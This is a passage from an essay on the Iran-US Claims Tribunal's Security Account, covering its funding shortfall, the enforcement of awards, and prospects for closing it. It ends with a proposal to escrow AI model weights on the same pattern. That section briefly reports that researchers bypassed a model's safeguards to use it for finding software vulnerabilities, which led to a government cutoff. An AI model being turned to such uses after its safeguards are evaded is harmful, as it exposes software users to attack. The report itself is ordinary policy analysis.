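Iran now conceded that it had not complied with the letter of the Accords, though it still claimed to have fulfilled their purpose. Its agent renewed the pledge, but only until the tribunal had disposed of the American counterclaim in Case B1. His stated reason for the limit was that no private American award remained unpaid.

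### The account reaches $500 million again

The account was refilled at some point after September 2004. The U.S. Treasury's *Periodic Report on the 1979 Iran National Emergency* (2020) lists a balance of $500,058,803.01 on 31 March 2020, which appears to be the most recent published figure. The interest account held another $131.2 million.

About $411 million must have been deposited, because the balance had risen by $406.8 million since March 2001 even though the account had paid out a further $4.5 million in awards. The money cannot have come from the accumulated interest, which was only $45.7 million in 2001 and had almost tripled since then. The new balance was less than $60,000 above the minimum set in Paragraph 7, so whoever made the deposit was almost certainly trying to reach that minimum.

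The Treasury's report does not say when the account was refilled or who paid. The money may have come from Iran, which had the duty to refill the account, or the two governments may have repeated what they did in 1991 and 1996, when the United States put money it owed Iran into the account. Without a date, it is also impossible to tell whether the 2004 ruling had any influence. Iran might have complied a month later, or fifteen years later as part of an unrelated deal.

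### Whether the guarantee failed

There is a case for calling the guarantee a failure. Iran let the account stay below the required minimum for almost twelve years, and possibly longer. The shortfall continued through a demand from the United States, a finding of breach and the first years of a second case. The account held less than 17 cents for every dollar that Americans were still claiming when Iran stopped paying into it. The tribunal took more than seven years to find Iran in breach and nearly four more to ask it to end the breach.

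The claimants still got their money, as Iran told the tribunal in 1999 and again in 2003. The totals support this, since the account paid about $218 million from 5 November 1992 to March 2020, less than the $253.6 million it held on the day the shortfall began. Even without the later deposits, it would have had about $36 million left.

Iran's forecast that the balance would suffice was correct, and the extra $246 million would have sat unused in Amsterdam. But nobody could have known this in 1992. The $36 million margin was only about 2.4% of the $1.5 billion in outstanding claims. If the tribunal had found for the claimants slightly more often, or awarded slightly more interest, the money in the account that November would have run out. The 1996 deposits and the interest account added to the margin, but once those were spent, the claimants would have depended on Iran's willingness to send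 new money.

The shortfall may also have led some companies to settle for less, a harm that the payment totals wouldn't show, although there is no direct evidence that any did. A company considering a settlement in 1995 had to take into account that the account was less than half full and that Iran was refusing to refill it. The United States argued in Case A28 that the minimum also gave Iran a reason to keep cooperating with the tribunal. Iran did keep cooperating after 1992, but it had large claims of its own to pursue there.

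The Security Account reliably paid awards from the billion dollars Iran handed over in 1981 and from later refills, because Iran no longer controlled that money. The duty to add more was only a promise, and when Iran broke it, neither the banks nor the tribunal could make Iran pay. American claimants were still safe after 1992 because the awards turned out to be smaller than the balance.

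## Collecting awards that the account did not secure

The Security Account pays only awards against Iran. When Iran or an Iranian company wins, it has to collect from the loser, and go to court if the loser refuses to pay. Article IV(3) of the Claims Settlement Declaration makes an award against either government enforceable "in the courts of any nation in accordance with its laws". The clause does not mention awards against private companies. The tribunal made some of those too, because an American company that sued Iran could lose on a counterclaim or owe Iran's legal costs.

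### Why only Iran posted security

In Case A28, Iran complained that the United States had no "reciprocal obligation" to secure awards against it. According to the Tribunal, the United States replied that it had accepted the account in place of all the restraints on Iranian property in force on 19 January 1981.

This explains why Iran had to leave money behind. Americans exchanged one hold on Iranian property for a smaller one, while Iranian claimants had no comparable hold on American money to give up. But this argument about what was fair in 1981 did not help an Iranian company that later had to collect an award from a business in Connecticut.

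### Case A21: must the United States pay for its companies?

In Case A21, Iran asked the tribunal to fill this gap with either a fund like the Security Account or a law that made American courts honour the tribunal's awards as they honour judgments from other American states. *Examination of the Mechanism Governing the Recognition and Enforcement of Awards* (Bababeig and Abbasi, 2024), by two Iranian law students, summarises Iran's arguments. Iran said that the Accords made awards "final and binding" and had replaced lawsuits with arbitration, so a winner should not have to start again in another court. It also argued that a treaty creates reciprocal commitments.

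The United States answered that the Accords contained no such mechanism and that an award could be final without making the government liable for a private company's debt.

The tribunal largely agreed with the United States on 4 May 1987. If the loser does not pay a "final and binding" arbitral award, the winner ordinarily asks a court to enforce it, and the tribunal saw nothing in the Accords that changed this for awards against Americans. However, it required each government to provide some procedure for enforcing awards, "at least as favorable" as its procedure for foreign arbitral awards, and to create one if none existed. An American judge, Lumbard (1992), later quoted this passage in *Iran Aircraft Industries v. Avco Corporation*.

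On the same day, in another case, the tribunal ordered the United States to have the Federal Reserve Bank of New York send Bank Markazi most of the money left in a fund for repaying bank loans. That money was already in an account that the Accords had created, so Iran needed no new guarantee.

The United States already had a procedure for enforcing awards against companies under the New York Convention. This 1958 treaty requires the courts of member states to enforce foreign arbitral awards unless the loser proves one of a few defences, such as an unfair hearing.

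### Gould: the courts enforce an award

The first big test was an award of 1984 against Gould Marketing, an American military supplier. According to Bababeig and Abbasi, Iran's Ministry of Defence was to receive $3,640,247 and some equipment that belonged to it. (They name the United States as the party that owed the money, but the ministry took Gould to court for it and later settled with Gould.)

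After three years without payment, the ministry went to a federal court in California. One question was whether the New York Convention covers an award made under a treaty rather than under a country's arbitration law. In 1989 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that it does, and the Supreme Court declined to review the ruling in 1990.

Iran had more trouble getting the equipment than the money. The trial court enforced the payment but excused Gould from delivering the equipment because American export restrictions prevented it, and told Iran it could ask again if the restrictions ended. In 1992 the Ninth Circuit reversed the ruling on the equipment and sent the case back. Iran and Gould then settled. Gould paid an agreed sum and moved the equipment to a warehouse in the United States.

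Iran therefore won on the law in both appeals, but collecting on the 1984 award took until at least 1992, and the equipment was still in the United States at the end.

### Avco: the courts refuse

Starting in 1976, Avco, another American company, agreed to repair and replace helicopter engines for two Iranian state companies. In January 1982 it filed a claim against them for unpaid work. The dispute that later reached the American courts arose from a discussion about paperwork.

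At a conference in May 1985, Avco's lawyer asked whether the tribunal wanted thousands of invoices or an outside audit of Avco's summaries. Nils Mangård, who chaired the panel, said the arbitrators would not be enthusiastic about "kilos and kilos of invoices" and suggested the audit. Neither Iran's lawyers nor the Iranian arbitrator attended. Avco hired the accounting firm Arthur Young, which checked Avco's ledgers against the invoices and found one discrepancy, of $240.14.

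By the hearing in September 1986, Mangård had resigned. An Iranian arbitrator, Parviz Ansari, asked why Avco had not submitted the invoices, and Avco's lawyer explained what had happened at the conference. Nobody told the lawyer that this was not enough. On 18 July 1988 the panel rejected the claims that rested on the audit. After setting off what each side owed, it found that Avco owed the Iranian companies $3,513,086.

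When Avco did not pay, the Iranian companies asked a federal court in Connecticut to enforce the award. They missed the deadline to answer Avco's motion, and the court ruled for Avco on 10 December 1991. The Second Circuit, the appeals court for Connecticut and neighbouring states, affirmed by two to one on 24 November 1992.

The Iranian companies argued that a "final and binding" award left the court nothing to review. Lumbard, writing for the majority, answered that those words only prevent a court from retrying the dispute. The losing party can still use the New York Convention's defences, one of which applies when a party was "unable to present his case". He concluded that the tribunal had misled Avco, "however unwittingly", by approving one kind of proof and then rejecting the claim because it lacked another.

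Judge Cardamone dissented. He thought Mangård had made an informal remark and had never ruled that summaries would be enough. Avco had notice of the risk from Ansari's question, yet its lawyer defended his choice and did not offer the invoices. Cardamone added that no earlier court, American or foreign, seemed to have applied this defence on the ground that arbitrators had failed to consider evidence.

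Avco had good reason to rely on the chairman in 1985 but less by the end of the 1986 hearing, and a careful lawyer might have sent the invoices anyway. The case was close, and different judges could easily have enforced the award. No claimant paid from the Security Account ever faced the risk that payment would depend on which judges heard an enforcement case.

The ruling came 19 days after the Security Account fell below its minimum, so it cannot be why Iran at first failed to refill the account. Iran later used the ruling, listing unenforced awards among the American wrongs that it said excused the shortfall.

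### Case A27: the United States pays for its court's mistake

Iran challenged the refusal before the tribunal in The Hague as Case A27. It argued that the Second Circuit's ruling was what the tribunal had warned against in Case A21, a procedure that existed but ended in non-enforcement. It also argued that the court should not have applied the New York Convention, because the Convention was written for foreign awards. An award made under a treaty between two states, it said, is an international one, which a national court may check for authenticity but not for fairness.

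The United States believed that it only had to have a procedure for enforcing awards, give Iran access to it and apply it without discrimination, and that it had done all three. In its view, if a court found that an award met one of the Convention's exceptions, the procedure had worked as it should.

In June 1998 the tribunal held the United States liable. As Bababeig and Abbasi explain, it decided that the Second Circuit had misread the award. The panel that issued the award had rejected Avco's claims because Avco had not shown that Iran owed the money, and original invoices were irrelevant to that decision. Under international law a state is responsible for its courts' errors, so the United States had to pay the amount Avco had left unpaid.

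The tribunal was defending its own work here, and its explanation is harder to accept because the panel wrote in the 1988 award that it could not grant the claim "solely on the basis of an affidavit and a list of invoices", which sounds like a complaint about missing documents. But that sentence can also support the tribunal's reading, since an audit proves that Avco sent a bill but not that the customer owed it.

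The tribunal did not decide whether the New York Convention is a proper way to enforce its awards. It noted a tension between the Convention's exceptions and the duty to treat awards as final, but considered the conflict unproven. Winning this point would have been risky for Iran, because the Convention had allowed its Ministry of Defence to take Gould to court.

In *Concurring Opinion of Koorosh H. Ameli*, the Iranian arbitrator Ameli (1998) gives the interest rate as 10% from the 1988 award to the Second Circuit's ruling and about 5% after that. Simple interest at those rates would have raised the $3.5 million debt to about $5 million by November 1992 and $6 million or slightly more by June 1998.

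The tribunal refused to make the United States pay Iran's legal costs in the Second Circuit. Ameli thought this mattered more than it seemed, because Iran had also asked for the value of 24 other awards of legal costs against Americans. These averaged $15,000 each, or about $360,000 altogether. According to Quimbee's *Islamic Republic of Iran v. The United States of America*, a case summary for law students, Iran argued that American courts would probably refuse to enforce these as well. The tribunal rejected the request because Iran had not yet tried to enforce them.

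Ameli agreed with that result but pointed out that suing over $15,000 in an American court costs more than $15,000, so no sensible claimant will sue if the winner cannot recover its legal fees. He called this a "free ticket" for the companies not to pay. His arithmetic is convincing for small awards. The Security Account avoided this problem because claimants with small awards did not have to hire anyone to collect them.

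Iran's position on national courts depended on whether it was the party seeking help. In Cases A21 and A27, it told the tribunal that these courts were an inadequate way to collect awards. In Case A28, where the United States sought help, Iran relied on Article IV(3) to argue that enforcement should stay in those courts.

### What became of the Avco money

The United States did pay the award in Case A27. A settlement that Iran and Avco signed on 31 May 2001 states that it had done so, and Iran's signature is good proof because Iran was the creditor. This may be the payment that the tribunal called for in August 1998, which Mosk cited as a precedent in Case A28.

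The same settlement, which the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal recorded in September 2001, ended the rest of the Avco case. Avco agreed to pay Iran another $1.2 million by bank cheque. Without an escrow, the parties had to make their own arrangements to secure payment. Avco had to deliver the cheque within three business days of the award. If the bank failed to honour it for any reason, or the money did not reach Iran within 60 days, the settlement was void and the tribunal would resume the case. The Esso companies needed no such protection when they settled with Iran in 1983, because the money was already in the Netherlands.

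Avco also still had Iranian engines and parts, which the American embargo stopped it from shipping. It agreed to apply for export licences and, if it did not get them, to store the equipment free of charge in Bridgeport, Connecticut, for four years. Iran would pay half the storage cost for the next two years. After that, it would have to sell the equipment or move it elsewhere in the United States. The American government had already taken seven of the engines on the list in 1985.

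Iran kept the right to claim the value of the equipment from the United States in Case B61, a much larger case about military goods. Iran sought about $2.2 billion in that case, according to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Partial Award, Award No. 601-A3/A8/A9/A14/B61-FT*, and the tribunal eventually awarded it nothing.

### The danger from other creditors

A winner whose award is unsecured can also lose the money to someone else. The best example comes from outside the Tribunal. In May 1997, arbitrators at the International Chamber of Commerce, which runs commercial arbitrations, awarded Iran's Ministry of Defence about $2.8 million plus interest against Cubic, a Californian company that had resold an air combat training system Iran had ordered. Cubic refused to pay, and the ministry got a federal court to confirm the award in December 1998.

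Dariush Elahi had won a judgment of more than $311 million against Iran for the assassination of his brother. In November 2001 he filed a lien on the ministry's judgment against Cubic so that Cubic's money would go to him. *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Reversal* (Garre, Katsas and colleagues, 2008) asked the Supreme Court to stop him, and the Court did so in 2009, almost 12 years after the award.

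The United States was protecting itself as much as it was protecting Iran. Iran was claiming compensation from the United States in The Hague for the same training system and had promised to subtract whatever it got from Cubic. If Elahi took Cubic's money, the United States might owe Iran more.

Awards of the claims tribunal have some protection that the Cubic award lacked. Congress has paid victims of terrorism part of what Iran owes them, and those who accept the money give up the right to attach property that is the subject of an international tribunal's award. But this binds only those who took the payment, whereas the Dutch treaties and the bailiff ban protected the Security Account against everyone in the Netherlands.

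### Awards against the United States itself

The American government has paid awards more reliably than the American companies have, but not always quickly. In the best-documented example, one of the smallest, the tribunal awarded Iran's national airline $8,757.31 plus interest on 30 November 1987 for services to American agencies before the revolution. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) owed $5,499.68 of this. When the State Department asked it to pay, the official responsible for approving payments refused to approve this one without a legal ruling.

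In *B-230244, Mar 28, 1988* (1988), GAO, Congress's audit agency, ruled that the FAA should pay promptly because the Accords bound the United States and the tribunal had jurisdiction. With 10% simple interest since July 1979, the FAA owed about $10,300. The whole delay was four months, and Iran did not have to go to court.

Larger sums usually came through settlements. In Case B1, which concerned Iran's purchases of American weapons, the United States paid $7.8 million for one claim and $278 million for another (McAsey, 2016, *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal*). The second payment was the 1991 settlement that put $18 million into the Security Account. It most likely covered military equipment that Iran had sent to the United States for repair. A little over three years earlier, in August 1988, the tribunal had ruled that the United States could lawfully refuse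 to export the equipment but had to compensate Iran for it.

### The settlement of January 2016

Iran had bought its American weapons through a trust fund. It paid money into the fund in advance, and the American government used that money to pay the suppliers. By 1979 the programme was worth $20 billion. After the revolution, Iran wanted its remaining money back, and it filed Case B1 in 1981.

On 17 January 2016, the two governments announced a settlement under which the United States would return $400 million from the fund and pay $1.3 billion in interest. They did not publish the full terms, but McAsey, a former legal adviser to the tribunal's president, concluded that the deal must concern all or part of Case B1, since no other remaining case involved such a fund.

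The interest was more than three times the principal, but Iran had waited decades for the money. Ameli wrote in 1998 that the tribunal had consistently used a rate of 10% in claims between the two governments. At 10% simple interest, $400 million earns $1.4 billion in 35 years. The tribunal might have chosen a lower rate, as it did for part of the period in Case A27, so this doesn't prove that the United States got a good deal. But it suggests that the interest was within the range of what Iran could have won.

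Critics called the payment a ransom because Iran released American prisoners at about the same time. Whether or not the two were connected, the governments settled when it suited both of them politically. Iran had been unable to force payment for the previous 35 years, and it would have had nothing to enforce until the tribunal ruled on the claim.

### Award 604 and the Dutch bank account

The Accords also required the United States to arrange the return of Iranian property other than money. On 6 May 1992 the tribunal held that some of the American rules on this property broke the Accords, and that the United States owed Iran compensation for losses from goods it blocked under its export controls. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Partial Award* (2020), known as Award 604, set the compensation for mostly non-military goods almost 28 years later, on 10 March 2020. The claims covered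 items such as works for the Tehran Museum of Contemporary Art, aircraft parts and a set of musical instruments with their bows.

In late 2023, Iranian state media reported that the United States had paid $43 million under this award, including interest, into "Iran's account" at a Dutch bank. They cited the Iranian government's legal office, which had no obvious reason to invent a payment by its opponent. The report did not name the bank or identify the account.

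The description could fit the Security Account, since the money in it is Iran's. But that account is in the name of Algeria's central bank, and the tribunal had refused to let the United States pay its debts into it without Iran's consent. It is also unclear why Iran would have consented, since the account already held enough money by March 2020. Bababeig and Abbasi write that Iran took steps to restore the balance as early as 2005. If that is correct, Iran acted soon after the tribunal's 2004 request.

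An account that Iran controlled is therefore more likely, perhaps one at the Dutch central bank, which had handled the 2016 payment. This is an inference. The Treasury's last published balance for the Security Account is from before the payment, so it does not show whether the money was deposited in that account.

### Secured and unsecured awards compared

The Security Account paid every award against Iran in full, and no claimant had to sue to collect. The longest documented wait between an award and its payment notice was 87 days, for the small claims, and the two governments had chosen that delay. Iran had much less consistent results when it was the creditor.

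| Award in Iran's favour | Who owed it | What Iran received | Time from award to payment | Further proceedings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gould, 1984 | Company | A negotiated sum; equipment moved to an American warehouse | More than 7 years | Trial court and two appeals |
| Avco, 1988 | Company, then the United States | Full amount with interest, from the United States | About 10 to 13 years | Trial court, one appeal and a new tribunal case |
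| 24 awards of legal costs | Companies | Nothing by June 1998 | – | None attempted |
| Iran Air (FAA share), 1987 | United States | Full payment approved | 4 months to approval | A ruling by Congress's auditors |
| Award 604, 2020 | United States | $43 million, by Iran's account | About 3½ years | None reported |

As far as these cases show, by 2001 Iran had recovered something on only two of the 26 awards against American companies in the table. But those two made up 95% of the money awarded: $7.2 million before later interest, against about $360,000 for the other 24. Iran may have received less than the full amount from Gould. Only large awards were worth going to court to collect, whereas the Security Account paid large and small awards in the same way.

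The comparison probably makes unsecured awards look harder to collect than they were. Gould and Avco are well known because they refused to pay, and a company that paid promptly would have left no court case. Iran also caused some of the delay itself, since its companies missed a deadline in the Avco case and it never tried to enforce the 24 small awards.

The debtors also differed. A private company that loses a few million dollars in arbitration has good reason to contest the award in court, but the American government had its own claims before the tribunal and a reputation to protect. Its record of paying without a fund behind it is weak evidence of what Iran would have done. The settlements of 1991, 1996 and 2016 are even weaker evidence, because in each the governments bargained over more than the strength of a claim.

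Nobody can measure how often, without the account, Iran would have paid the American claimants who won, because the account covered every award against Iran.

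## Closing the account and returning what is left

Under paragraph 7 of the General Declaration, whatever is left in the Security Account goes back to Iran once the tribunal's president certifies that Iran has satisfied every award against it. The paragraph sets no closing date, allows no partial release as claims run out, and names nobody who could certify in the president's place.

In Case A28, the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal interpreted this to mean that the president could not certify while "certain claims against Iran remain outstanding". That makes sense, because a literal reading would have let the president certify whenever there was no unpaid award, which was often the case in the 1980s because the account paid each award promptly. Iran could then have taken its money back between two awards.

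### The counterclaim in Case B1

The end of the private claims did not meet this test. They are all now resolved, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Case A-34*, a May 2026 note by London barristers, but the United States also had a counterclaim in Case B1, Iran's case about its purchases of American weapons.

The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Award No. ITL 83-B1-FT* (2004) describes the dispute. Between 1974 and 1977 Iran signed contracts for 80 F-14 fighters and almost 700 Phoenix missiles. The standard terms required Iran to guard classified parts and information as strictly as the United States did. On 31 March 1982 the United States claimed that Iran had broken this promise and forced it to modify its own equipment at great expense. It asked Iran to pay for those changes and any that became necessary later.

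Iran answered that the United States had not identified any actual breach. It said that the only concrete complaint was that American experts could not visit Iran to check on the equipment, and that the right to visit came from a separate 1974 agreement rather than the sales contracts.

In Case A28 Iran argued that the counterclaim should not delay the closing of the account in any event. Paragraph 7 secures "claims against Iran", and Iran said a counterclaim is not a claim. The Accords give this some support, because the Claims Settlement Declaration mentions claims and counterclaims separately when it describes private cases. The Tribunal rejected the argument, and Noori, the Iranian appointee, accused the majority of a "flagrant rewriting" of the text. The majority relied on the later sentence about certification, which refers to awards. A counterclaim can end in an award against Iran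 just as a claim can. The majority's reading also fits the account's purpose better, since a creditor needs security just as much when Iran sued first.

The tribunal listed the ways in which the counterclaim could stop being a possible charge on the account: the United States could withdraw it, the two governments could settle it, or the tribunal could reject it or hold that it may only reduce what the United States owes Iran. Suppose the tribunal finds that the United States owes Iran $200 million in Case B1 and Iran owes $300 million on the counterclaim. If the counterclaim can only reduce the American debt, neither side pays and the account is untouched. Otherwise Iran owes a net $100 million, which the account would pay.

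On 9 September 2004, the day it asked Iran to refill the account, the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal ruled that it could hear counterclaims by one government against the other, provided they already existed on 19 January 1981 and arose from the same contracts as the main claim. It found the wording and purpose of the Declaration inconclusive on this question, so it looked at what the two governments had done. Iranian ministries and state companies had filed such counterclaims, and Iran had not objected to them in principle in its first reply in Case B1. The tribunal left for the final judgment whether this counterclaim met those conditions, whether it was specific enough, and whether it could do more than reduce an American debt.

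The counterclaim was by then 22 years old. After a conference in November 1983, the award records no further step until June 1989. Iran then took 15 months to file a reply, and in 2001 the United States opposed an early decision on jurisdiction. Delay costs the United States little beyond half of the Dutch bank's fee, while Iran can't use half a billion dollars. That gives the United States a reason to be patient, but doesn't prove this was its motive.

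The 2004 award appears to be the last published ruling on the counterclaim. The counterclaim, or some other claim against Iran, probably survived the settlement of January 2016. That settlement covered at least part of Case B1, and its unpublished terms could have ended the counterclaim too, but the account still held just over $500 million in March 2020. If the settlement had removed the last claim against Iran, Iran would have had good reason to ask for certification and the return of its money. McAsey also lists an Iranian claim in Case B1, reportedly for $5 billion in undelivered goods, on which he found no public award.

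### Dollar Account No. 1, a fund with no rule for its surplus

Paragraph 7 at least specifies who gets the leftover money. Another fund from January 1981 had no such rule, and Iran had to litigate for four and a half years to recover most of the surplus.

Dollar Account No. 1 held the $3.667 billion that the Bank of England sent to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to repay loans to Iran from groups of banks. According to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Award No. ITL 63-A15(I:G)-FT* (1986), repaying the loans that the two sides had identified left just over $4 million. More money came back because Iran had already paid some of the foreign banks directly. With interest, the balance reached $399.3 million at the end of 1983 and $485,412,927.86 on 31 March 1986.

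The Accords required any surplus in Dollar Account No. 2, the fund for other bank debts, to go to Bank Markazi. American negotiators had drafted a clause that would have moved the surplus from the first fund into the second, but they put it in a longer document of technical instructions. Iran rejected that document for other reasons, so the clause was not adopted. Even so, on 20 January 1981 Bank Markazi and the U.S. Treasury each instructed the New York bank as if the clause applied. The Treasury reversed its instruction ten days later, and Bank Markazi withdrew its own after ten months.

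Iran filed its claim in October 1982. It argued that it owned the money, that the United States held it as a trustee, and that keeping it would be unjust enrichment. The United States accepted that Iran should eventually get the surplus, but said this could happen only after all claims against Iran had been satisfied and under a new agreement.

The tribunal based its decision on General Principle A, the American promise to restore Iran's financial position "in so far as possible" to what it had been before the freeze. The United States argued that the principle was a mere preamble. The tribunal answered that the Accords describe it as a commitment, and that the United States could not fulfil it while holding Iranian money that no longer had a permitted use. The tribunal therefore did not need to decide whether the United States was a trustee.

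The tribunal also declined to make Iran wait until every claim on the fund had been paid, as Iran would have to with Dollar Account No. 2 and the Security Account. An Algerian bank controlled payments from those accounts, but the New York bank, acting for the United States, had sole control of Dollar Account No. 1, so one party to the dispute was holding the other's money.

On 20 August 1986 the tribunal gave the governments four months to agree on how much the fund still needed. The United States told banks to register their claims by 17 November, and they registered claims totaling $56.7 million. The United States then raised the proposed reserve to $63 million to allow for interest. Iran denied that the fund owed any of this, but accepted the reserve to get the rest immediately.

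The talks still failed because the two sides could not agree on the wording of a release in which Iran would give up any claim over how the New York bank had run the fund. The United States also worried about appearances, because Americans were being held hostage in Lebanon and statements by Iranian officials had made the payment look like a concession. It asked the tribunal to declare the payment unrelated to the hostages and to have the money put in a trust account for the time being.

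The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Award No. 306-A15(I:G)-FT*, of 4 May 1987, ended the dispute over most of the money. The tribunal found no link to the hostages, citing statements by Iran's prime minister and speaker of parliament. It wrote the release itself, refused the trust account, and ordered the United States to send everything above the reserve to Bank Markazi's account at the Bank of England. That was about $450 million, based on the fund's March 1987 balance.

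A short clause in 1981 could have prevented most of this. It should have named the recipient and set a deadline for banks to register claims. The New York bank could then have kept a reserve equal to the face value of the registered claims plus interest, and paid out the rest within, say, 30 days. The clause should also have included the wording of the release and let the tribunal settle any disagreement about the reserve.

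The same clause would have worked less well for the Security Account. Loan balances are fairly easy to check, but a damages claim can be for almost any amount until someone decides it. In Case A28, the United States said the pending claims, including its counterclaim, totaled more than $500 million. If that was right, a reserve based on face value would have released nothing from the minimum balance. A good surplus clause for such an account would also need a deadline for deciding the last claims, or a neutral person to estimate their value.

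### The tribunal and the account in 2026

The tribunal still has cases to decide, all of them between the two governments. *Hague Tribunal Claims Could Be Iran's Last Bargaining Chip*, a January 2026 note by the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner, reports that the tribunal heard arguments in the largest of Iran's remaining cases in 2019 and had not yet decided it. Charles Brower, a former American member, suggested in 2023 that the governments settle all the remaining contract cases at once.

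Because Iran's own claims cannot lead to an award against Iran, they do not delay certification unless they come with a counterclaim. But disputes about the Accords themselves have no filing deadline, and the tribunal can award damages in them. Even after the counterclaim is no longer pending, the United States could file a new case against Iran for as long as the tribunal exists. The ruling in Case A28 suggests that only pending claims prevent certification. If the president also had to wait for possible future claims, the account might never close.

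The recent wars have added to the list of cases. Press TV's *Iranian courts demand US pay $290 billion for decades-long hostile actions* (2026), from Iranian state media, reports that they lasted 12 days in June 2025 and 40 days from 28 February 2026. Iran has reportedly filed Case A34 over American military operations since early 2025, relying on Paragraph 1 of the General Declaration, in which the United States pledged not to intervene in Iran's internal affairs.

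Doughty Street Chambers expect the United States to reuse its defence from Case A30 in the new case. In A30, a 1996 case about sanctions and alleged covert operations, the United States argued that Paragraph 1 was a political commitment with no legal force. It had lost a similar argument about General Principle A in 1986. Case A30 is still undecided after 30 years, so a quick ruling on the new case is unlikely. The new filing shows that Iran regards the Accords as binding despite the war.

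The reported terms of the memorandum that the United States and Iran reached in June 2026 concern money outside the Security Account. The New Indian Express's *US likely to release frozen Iranian assets worth 12 billion dollars* (2026) quoted an American official who called the deal "pay-for-performance", with no money released until Iran carried out its commitments. Iran's president said that $6 billion held in Qatar would be released, according to Press TV's *Pezeshkian* (2026). The memorandum also mentions at least $300 billion for rebuilding Iran (CNA's *Iran seeks US$290 billion in damages against the US*, 2026).

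None of these terms changes Paragraph 7. The governments could still use a final peace deal to close the account, either by amending the Accords or by dropping the counterclaim if it is the last obstacle.

The account is probably still open. No certification has been announced, and the Dutch government's treaty register listed the 1981 notes with the United States as in force on 24 December 2025. The register is weak evidence, since the notes have no expiry date and could outlast the account. The March 2020 balance, about $631 million including the interest account, is better evidence, but it is more than six years old.

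### Who else wants the money

Other parties besides Iran would be interested in a payment of that size. Kaplan's *Victims of Iranian-sponsored terror asking Trump to demand restitution* (2026) reported that in July 2026 a coalition of terrorism victims demanded that Iran pay them before the United States returned or unfroze any Iranian funds in a peace deal. El Financiero's *Acuerdo entre Irán y Donald Trump* (2026) put the funds at stake at $24 billion to $100 billion. The Security Account is small by comparison, and a single judgment like Dariush Elahi's, for more than $311 million, would take about half of it.

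An Iranian judicial official told Press TV in November 2026 that Iranian courts had also issued judgments against the United States, ordering it to pay more than $290 billion. Iran could use these judgments in bargaining over the victims' demands, but they don't put the account's remaining balance at risk, since that money belongs to Iran.

The Dutch government's agreement with the United States gives immunity from attachment only to funds "held in the Security Account" and to the Settlement Bank's deposits with other banks. On this wording, the remainder would lose its treaty immunity as soon as it left the account for Bank Markazi, and the order to Dutch bailiffs would no longer cover it.

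The money might still be protected, because many countries' laws separately shield the property of foreign central banks. The greater danger may be in the transfer, since dollar payments between foreign banks usually pass through a bank in the United States, where the victims hold their judgments and the government enforces its sanctions. Iran would be safer if it took the money in euros or received it in an account at the Dutch central bank.

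If an American court seized the remaining money on its way back to Iran, Iran would have a good argument that the United States should replace it. In 1986 the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal called returning the remainder the "final step" in restoring Iran's financial position, as the United States had promised to do. The United States has had to pay for a mistake by its courts once before, in the Avco case.

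Iran would have a weaker case if creditors seized the money after it arrived. When the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal ordered the 1987 transfer, it held that the United States would have met its obligation once the money reached the account Iran had chosen. By that reasoning, Iran would bear the risk of choosing an unsafe bank. The drafters could have reduced both risks by extending the treaty immunity to cover the final transfer and a fixed period after it.

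## Building an escrow for AI model weights on this pattern

In 1981 American claimants lost their attachments on Iranian property and had to rely on a fund that Iran could not take back. A country might one day make a similar trade by agreeing not to build the most advanced AI in return for the use of another country's. If the supplier later cut off access, the country that made the trade would have no system of its own to fall back on.

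An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer sets by training the model on data. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos but Major Questions Remain*, the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic typically keep their weights on servers in the United States. Foreign customers send requests and get answers over the internet but never hold the weights. The developer can stop answering at any time, and its government can order it to stop.

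Researchers have sketched trades of this kind. *Sharing the AI Windfall* discusses Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", in which a coalition of states, probably led by the United States, would share the benefits of AI to encourage other countries to develop it safely. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis list three things that rich countries could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished models, and profits. Access is probably the cheapest to give, since the models already exist, and it is the easiest to take back.

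### The June 2026 cutoff

On Tuesday 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model: Claude Fable 5 for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday the company received a government letter ordering it to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

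The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find flaws in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argued that much weaker models could find the same flaws. But a senior White House official told Politico that the government had turned to the controls only "after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House’s export controls on Anthropic*. Anthropic trained a new filter against the technique, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

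This cutoff was relatively mild, because customers kept Anthropic's older models throughout. But many allied governments already relied on Mythos for cybersecurity work, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Access resumed first for a group of American organisations, which the government cleared to use Mythos 5 on 26 June. Four days later, Anthropic was still working with officials on access for its other partners, including the foreign ones.

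The law gives foreign users little protection against another order. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarizes an essay by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, describes the June order as the first use of export controls against a live AI model. Rozenshtein found no coherent legal standard for when the government may use them this way. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). In August the administration reportedly finished a framework for releasing advanced models. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The administration has not published it, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says it is unknown whether the framework stops companies from sharing models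 with foreign governments.

*Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* reported that many foreign governments and companies were speeding up efforts to get AI that nobody else could switch off. Few of them can build a leading model, however, and Digital Watch suggested that the realistic options for many governments lie between full dependence and full independence.

Iran had a comparable experience when the United States froze its bank deposits in November 1979. But in an escrow of American model weights, the United States would have to leave something valuable in a third country and give up the power to take it back, as Iran did in 1981.

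### Proposals for guaranteed access

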